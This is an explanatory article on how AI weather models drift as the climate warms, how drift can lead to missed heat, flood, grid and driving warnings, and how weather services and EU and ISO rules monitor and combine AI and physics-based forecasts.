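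A network trained on simulated data also learns the simulator's errors. An emulator that matches unseen simulations is faithful to the physics-based model, but Beucler and colleagues stress that this does not show it is faithful to the Earth. A developer can correct the simulator's biases by fine-tuning the network on real analyses, but those come from the recent climate, so too much fine-tuning could undo what the network learned about warmer climates.

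Simulations can also make up for a lack of independent examples. The roughly 40 years of reanalysis contain few separate cases of slow variations such as El Niño. *Long-Range Distillation* (Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2025) used an AI emulator, DLESyM, to simulate 18,000 years of weather in four hours on 96 graphics processors. It discarded the roughly 14% of runs that became unstable and used about 11,000 of the simulated years to train a second network to forecast a weekly average four weeks ahead in a single step.

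In the simulation, a network trained on 11,000 years of data had a 14% lower error for near-surface temperature than one trained on 40 years. A network trained on 40 years' worth of data drawn at random from the whole simulation also learned better than one trained on 100 consecutive years, so variety mattered more than the number of examples. The gains were smaller in real forecasts for 2018–2022. After fine-tuning on ERA5, the network first trained on the simulation beat an identical one trained only on ERA5 but did slightly worse than ECMWF's ensemble.

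This method helps more with a shortage of data than with warming. DLESyM learned from reanalysis, and Martin and colleagues started its simulations from weather between 2008 and 2016. Thousands of extra simulated years can give a network more examples of that climate without including a hotter one.

### Steering a forecast towards a warmer state

It is also possible to leave a network's internal numbers alone and steer it during each forecast. Aich, Fürst and colleagues (2026), in *WIND*, did this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover real data from copies obscured by random noise. They trained it on short sequences of ERA5 maps. To make a forecast, WIND starts with a map of the present weather followed by frames of pure noise, then removes the noise in small steps. If Z is the partly cleaned sequence and Y is a condition that the forecast should meet, each step follows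 the direction

∇ log p(Z|Y) = ∇ log p(Z) + ∇ log p(Y|Z)

The first term on the right moves the sequence towards weather like that in the training data, and the second moves it towards the condition. In the climate test, the condition fixed the global averages of temperature and humidity but not the local weather.

Aich and colleagues applied this to Storm Bernd, which brought extreme rain to Germany in July 2021. They warmed the starting state by 2 K, raised its specific humidity by 14% and ran 50 forecasts of 24 hours each. With steering, peak rainfall averaged 13.9% higher than in forecasts from the unchanged state. Without steering, it averaged only 7.0% higher, because the network drifted back towards its training climate and lost about half of the effect within a day.

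The 13.9% is not an independent estimate of how warming would affect the storm. The researchers supplied 14% more moisture, the steering kept it in place, and horizontal wind speeds changed by less than 1%. If rainfall is roughly proportional to the moisture that winds carry into a storm, this set-up should produce about 14% more rain. The test does show that steering can hold a network in an unfamiliar state and that WIND turns the extra moisture into rain. Aich and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that WIND runs slowly and underestimates extreme events like Bernd.

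For everyday forecasts, an operator might use a similar condition to keep the global mean temperature from drifting during the forecast. This would not correct regional errors that cancel out in the global mean, such as GraphCast's opposite drifts over land and the tropical oceans in the simulated 2049.

### The cost of each update

Fine-tuning takes relatively little computing. The Canadian project used 37.4 days of processor time, compared with about 900 for GraphCast's original training on a different type of chip. Validation takes longer. ECMWF declared Cycle 50r1 ready for implementation in September 2025, eight months before it went live (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026, *50r1 AIFS2 presentation*). Tools that use the forecasts also need updating. For example, ecPoint, which adjusts rainfall forecasts for local variation, must be recalibrated for each new cycle (ECMWF, 2026, *Blog from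 May, 2026*).

Developers also have little data from a new analysis system when they need it most. When ECMWF prepared AIFS version 2, it had experimental Cycle 50r1 analyses only for mid-May to September 2024 and for December 2024. Those five and a half months include almost a whole northern summer but only one month of winter and very little spring. ECMWF added analyses from the existing system, which cover every season but lack the changes that made the update necessary.

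Each update also interrupts the record of errors that a drift detector needs. A trend test can take 11 years even when there is little noise, and a model that is replaced after one year provides only one annual data point. An operator can run the old and new versions side by side to measure the jump in error between them, but a short overlap gives an imprecise measurement. If the daily difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 K and only every fifth day adds new information, three months of overlap measure the jump with a standard error of about 0.12 K, which equals four years of drift at 0.03 K a year.

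Running every new version on the same set of past years gives a better baseline, provided that developers leave those years out of all training. They lose some scarce recent training data, but the comparison stays valid after each update. The operator can also keep one old model running unchanged for comparison. ECMWF's real-time runs of other developers' AI models can no longer serve this purpose, because ECMWF ended them when Cycle 50r1 went live.

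### Dependence on observations and physics

Retraining updates a model to match its training data, which still depend on physics-based models. Beucler and colleagues note that leading AI weather models learn from reanalyses, usually start from analyses that a physics-based model helped to produce, and often use physics-based forecasts as inputs for predictions several weeks ahead. Even systems that learn directly from observations use some products that include physical modelling. Lam and colleagues likewise say that GraphCast should not be seen as a replacement for traditional forecasting.

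A weather service that stops maintaining its physics-based model would therefore also weaken its AI model. Losing observations would weaken it too. If a region launched fewer weather balloons, its analyses would rely more on the physics-based model's short forecasts, which would make both the AI model's starting data and the labels for its next round of training less accurate.

Frequent retraining cannot correct an error in the analysis used as training data, such as a warming trend that is too weak in some region, because each new version learns the error again. To find such an error, operators need to check every version against the same independent weather stations.

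## When does silent drift become a safety problem?

A model's loss of accuracy endangers people when it changes what someone does. This is most likely when the errors fall on the few days that matter and a fixed threshold decides whether anyone acts. The danger is greater if nobody checks the model against an independent source, if many organisations rely on models with the same fault, or if people learn the true outcome too late to correct the next decision.

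### From a wrong output to an injury

Abrecht and colleagues describe how a weakness in a network can lead to an accident in automated driving. They use a chain of events from ISO 21448, a standard that covers hazards in systems with no technical fault. Suppose a network was never trained on a certain kind of stop sign. This has no effect until the car meets one. The network may then fail to recognise the sign, and the car may not stop. But if the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, the car stops anyway and nobody is in danger.

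A smaller forecast error can have worse consequences than a larger one. If a city opens cooling centres when the forecast reaches 35 °C, they will open on a 40 °C day that was forecast at 38 °C, an error of 2 °C. They will stay shut on a 35.5 °C day that was forecast at 34.5 °C, although the error is only 1 °C.

Some errors also do far more harm than others. Abrecht and colleagues note that safety engineers typically multiply how often a situation occurs by how severe its consequences are, while ordinary training gives every example the same weight. If an error on a heatwave day does a thousand times as much harm as one on any other day, then three heatwave days a year matter about eight times as much as the other 362 days combined, but they make up less than 1% of the training examples.

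The risk also depends on the direction of the drift. A cold bias leads to fewer heat warnings and more frost warnings. Unnecessary frost warnings may teach people to ignore them, but a heatwave without a warning is usually worse.

### A day one degree above the threshold

An illustrative example shows how sensitive a threshold is to bias. A service issues a heat warning whenever its forecast exceeds a threshold, and the day turns out to be 1 K above it. Forecast errors follow a bell curve with a mean of b and a standard deviation of 1.5 K. The chance of a warning is then

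P(warning) = Φ((1 + b) / 1.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table also includes a day 3 K above the threshold.

| Forecast bias | Warning on a day 1 K above | Warning on a day 3 K above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 98% |
| −0.30 K | 68% | 96% |
| −0.91 K | 52% | 92% |

Ten years of drift at 0.03 K a year would produce the bias in the middle row. The larger bias in the last row is the one Landsberg and Barnes measured in FourCastNet's nine-day winter forecasts for the hottest tenth of days. It may not come from old training data, and nine-day forecasts usually scatter by more than 1.5 K, so the last row is not an estimate of how many heat warnings FourCastNet would miss.

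The larger bias raises the share of missed warnings from 25% to 48% on the milder day and from about 2% to 8% on the hotter day. If the bias affects only the hottest tenth of days, the RMSE over all days rises by just 2%.

A bias is much less dangerous if the operator knows about it. Adding 0.91 K to each forecast for a hot day would restore the 75% chance of a warning. Many weather services already use past errors to correct their forecasts statistically. Refitting that correction every year would remove much of a slow drift, even if nobody had identified the drift, but it would not remove an error that the reference data share with the model.

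### Floods, power grids and cars

The same conditions apply unevenly to other uses.

| Use | What triggers action | Available check | When errors become visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat warnings | Forecast temperature | Thermometers | Within days |
| Flood warnings | Forecast river level or flow | River gauges | Within days, but very large floods are rare |
| Power grids | Forecast shortage of spare capacity | Metered demand | Within hours |
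| Automated driving | Detection of an obstacle | Other sensors, sometimes a driver | Sometimes only after a near miss or crash |

Flood models can fail more completely than the heat-warning example suggests. Baste and colleagues found that the highest flow their neural networks for Swiss rivers could predict averaged 73 mm a day. If a service used a network with that limit and set its highest warning level at 80 mm a day, no amount of rain would trigger that warning. The operator might not discover the problem for a long time, because any one gauge has an 82% chance of going ten years without a 50-year flood.

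Grid operators keep spare generating capacity in case demand exceeds the forecast. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and the reserve covers errors of up to three standard deviations, the reserve falls short in 0.13% of hours. If the model then underestimates demand by half a standard deviation on average, the share rises to 0.62%, almost five times as high. Heat also reduces the output of many power stations and the capacity of overhead lines, so a temperature forecast that is too cool can make operators expect both too little demand and too much supply.

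Grids are protected from much of the slow drift because operators see actual demand almost immediately. A sudden heatwave after years of mild summers is more dangerous, especially if neighbouring grids use the same weather forecast and all expect to import power from one another. In winter, a cold bias would make operators prepare for too much heating demand, which costs money but leaves more spare capacity.

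In automated driving, a whole fleet may use the same network, so every car can have the same weakness. Abrecht and colleagues also warn that average scores can hide dangerous errors by counting distant objects as heavily as nearby ones, which usually matter more for safety. A network could become slightly better at detecting distant cars and slightly worse at detecting pedestrians just ahead without any change in its average score. They add that a network's confidence becomes less reliable on unfamiliar data, which makes it harder to determine when the car should slow down or hand over control.

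### When several models make the same mistake

Comparing several models is a poor safeguard if they share a bias. Suppose the service averages three forecasts with independent errors for the day 1 K above the threshold. If all three are unbiased, averaging raises the chance of a warning from 75% to 88%. If all three have the cold bias of 0.91 K, the chance rises only from 52% to 54%, because averaging reduces the scatter but not the bias.

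Zhang and colleagues looked for shared errors in GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They classified each two-day forecast by whether it exceeded the old record, then calculated the correlation between models, which was positive for every pair of AI models. They conclude that the models tend to make errors on the same events, perhaps because the models learned the same biases from their common training data.

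The correlations alone do not prove that the models tend to miss the same records. Two accurate models would also be positively correlated, because both would predict the records that occurred. A stricter test would check whether, among records that occurred, a miss by one model made a miss by another more likely. The direction of the errors is better evidence, since the AI models were generally too cool on heat records and too warm on cold ones. Their agreement that a record will not occur is therefore only weak reassurance.

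The strength of the link between misses determines how much a second model helps. If two models each miss a share p of dangerous days, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

P(second model misses | first model misses) = p + ρ(1 − p)

When p = 25%, the second model fails to catch 25% of the first model's misses if the two models' misses are independent, and 70% if they have a correlation of 0.6.

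Organisations can also share a fault by using the same model. Anyone can download the ensemble version of ECMWF's AI model from its *AIFS ENS v2* page, which shows 1,702 downloads in a month. Many of those may be tests or repeat downloads. But if a weather service, a grid operator and an insurer all ran the model, agreement between their forecasts would not be independent evidence that the forecasts were right.

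A physics-based model is a better check because it calculates the weather differently, but the two kinds of model are not fully independent. According to ECMWF, AIFS ENS v2 starts from the same initial conditions as the main run of its physics-based system. If those conditions overstated soil moisture, both forecasts could be too cool, since evaporation uses energy that would otherwise heat the air. Only later measurements, such as thermometer readings, would reveal the error.

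### Should warnings depend on AI forecasts yet?

Zhang and colleagues want further verification and development before anyone relies solely on AI models for early warnings and disaster management. They also argue that communities prepare mainly for events like those of recent decades, so events far beyond the old record tend to be especially damaging. The AI models' errors were larger the further an event exceeded the record, so their forecasts would be worst for the events people are least prepared for.

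Waiting to use AI forecasts is also risky, because the AI ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble did. A weather service that waited until researchers had settled every doubt could miss extremes that AI forecasts would have shown were possible.

A service that corrects its physics-based forecasts has less to gain from the machine-learning models, since correction largely closed the gap between the two. A service in Australia also has less to gain than one in Asia. For records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 31–32% better than the raw physics-based ensemble's in Asia, but 9–12% better in Australia and the southern midlatitudes. WeatherGen's was only 1–2% better in those southern regions. However, the records of a single year strongly influence regional results.

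Wessel and colleagues caution that they tested only one variable in one year, and that it is still unknown whether AI models can forecast cyclones or rainfall beyond the historical record. They recommend testing the whole forecasting chain where possible, including statistical corrections, combinations of models and forecasters' judgement. This would come closer to measuring the quality of the forecasts the public receives than comparing raw models does.

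The two positions are more compatible than the rankings suggest. Zhang and colleagues object to relying on AI alone and want weather services to keep running both AI and physics-based models. Wessel and colleagues show that AI ensembles can improve heat forecasts, but they don't show that services can do without physics-based models. The evidence supports using AI forecasts for heat warnings now, alongside physics-based forecasts and with local checks against thermometers, but it is weaker for other extremes.

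### How weather services combine the two

Several major services already work this way. ECMWF (2025) introduced its AI ensemble to run alongside its physics-based system. ECMWF trained the current version on ERA5 data for 1979–2022, then fine-tuned it on analyses from 2018–2024. The newest training data were less than a year and a half old when this version went live in May 2026, so the climate had had little time to drift.

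The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) goes further with a hybrid ensemble that pools 31 physics-based forecasts with 31 AI forecasts and consistently outperforms either group on most major measures, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). NOAA is still working to improve its forecasts of hurricane intensity. A spokesperson for the National Weather Service, which produces NOAA's forecasts, told CBS News that the agency does not intend the AI models to replace the traditional ones.

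Pooling can weaken a correct warning if the forecasts in one group share a bias. Suppose that 15 of the 31 physics-based forecasts exceed a heat threshold but none of the AI forecasts do. The physics-based group gives a 48% chance of exceeding the threshold, while the pooled ensemble gives 24%. A service that warns the public at 30% would issue a warning if it used the physics-based forecasts alone, but not if it used the pooled ensemble. Forecasters can guard against this by checking each group separately before using the combined probability.

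NOAA's *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)*, by Du, Fu and colleagues (2026), calls for special training datasets of high-impact events and new methods of correcting errors in hybrid ensembles. These could help with rare extremes, but a dataset of past events would still contain few examples of heat beyond the historical range.

At the US National Hurricane Center, people make the final decision. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says forecasters tested the new AI models before using them for operational decisions and began including them in official forecasts during the 2025 season. Hogsett values the models partly because their errors differ from those of physics-based models. Across many storms, the official forecast was more accurate and consistent than any single model.

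Hurricane Isaias, which reached Florida in October 2026, illustrates the benefit of using both conventional and AI models. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first predicted a path towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The hurricane center's blend of models forecast the storm's strength better than the AI model did. One storm can't establish which method is safer, but relying on only one would have either directed early attention to the wrong coast or given a poorer estimate of the wind.

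Other services are at an earlier stage. The Met Office says its operational model is physics-based and that it is still developing its AI model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute.

Running both systems also lets a service fall back on physics-based forecasts if its AI model starts to produce implausible ones. The AI model is a less dependable fallback, because if it relies on the physics-based system for starting conditions, it loses its input when that system fails. A new version of the physics-based system will also very probably require a new AI model, according to ECMWF (2026). A service that runs its own copy of an ECMWF model therefore needs a plan for days when that copy doesn't match the current physics-based system.

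### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some operators and developers to watch for falling accuracy, but its main duties do not apply yet. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Article 72 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to monitor them afterwards. The wording before this year's amendment, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, requires them to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime.

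An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates.

| High-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

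Cooley also reports a special deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which could include some systems used by emergency services.

Whether an environmental model counts as high-risk depends on its use. Cooley's summary of the listed uses includes critical infrastructure but does not mention weather forecasting. A demand model that helps keep a power grid safe is therefore more likely to qualify than a model that produces public temperature forecasts. The amendment clarifies that an AI function that only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. For road vehicles, the Act leaves most of the detailed requirements to separate vehicle legislation.

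Even where the duties apply, a provider could follow a monitoring plan and still miss slow drift, since a trend test can take decades to detect it. The accuracy rule sets no single figure for all systems, so providers have to decide how large a decline their plan must be able to detect. Solozobov also notes that rules on continuous monitoring assume that outcome data are available. In a simulation with fraud records, he scored how well the available evidence supported decisions while the true answers were delayed. After 60 days the score was 0.418 without drift and 0.242 when the relationship between inputs and answers had changed. The scale is Solozobov's own and the data are unrelated to climate, but operators of land-cover maps face the same lack of timely outcome data.

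Providers must also report serious incidents, including deaths and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This duty depends on someone connecting the harm to the AI system, which is easier after a crash than after a heatwave that came without a warning.

### Safety standards for automated driving

ISO 21448 addresses change over time more directly. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable. Once the cars are on the road, developers must also monitor them to check that estimate and identify new risks as the surroundings change. In principle, this covers a warmer climate, along with electric scooters and anything else absent during development.

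Meeting that requirement with crash data alone would be slow. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 10% rise in the crash rate between two periods with equal mileage, a company would need about 2,200 crashes in each. It can learn faster from milder, more frequent warning signs, such as hard braking or conflicting camera and radar readings. Those signs are useful only if they rise with the danger, so the company still has to compare them with carefully labelled recordings from recent drives.

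Abrecht and colleagues recommend weighting dangerous errors more heavily in tests and keeping separate test sets for unusual conditions. For climate drift, a developer could keep a set of smoky, snowless or unusually green scenes and test every new version on it to see whether the network performs well in those conditions. Field monitoring would show whether such conditions were becoming more common.

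### Tracing harm back to drift

The evidence on AI weather models covers forecast errors but not injuries. Zhang and colleagues, Wessel and colleagues, and Landsberg and Barnes compared forecasts with measured or reconstructed weather. None of them tested whether a worse forecast led to a missed warning, or a missed warning to a death. Deaths in a record heatwave are not enough to show that the forecast failed, because people also die in well-predicted heatwaves.

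Even a missed warning would be hard to attribute to drift. In the illustrative example, an unbiased model misses 25% of days that are 1 K above the threshold, while a model with ten years of drift misses 32%. Drift therefore causes only about a fifth of the second model's misses, and the forecast alone cannot show which ones. With the larger bias of 0.91 K, drift still causes slightly less than half of the misses.

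Investigators could learn more from many warnings than from one. They could run the old model and a recently retrained version from the same starting data for every dangerous day over several years, then count the days on which only the retrained version would have triggered a warning. They would also have to count the extra false alarms, because a version that predicted temperatures that were too high would also catch more dangerous days. To estimate the harm, they would then need to know how many people would have acted on the additional warnings, which depends on public trust, how much notice people had and whether they had somewhere cool to go.
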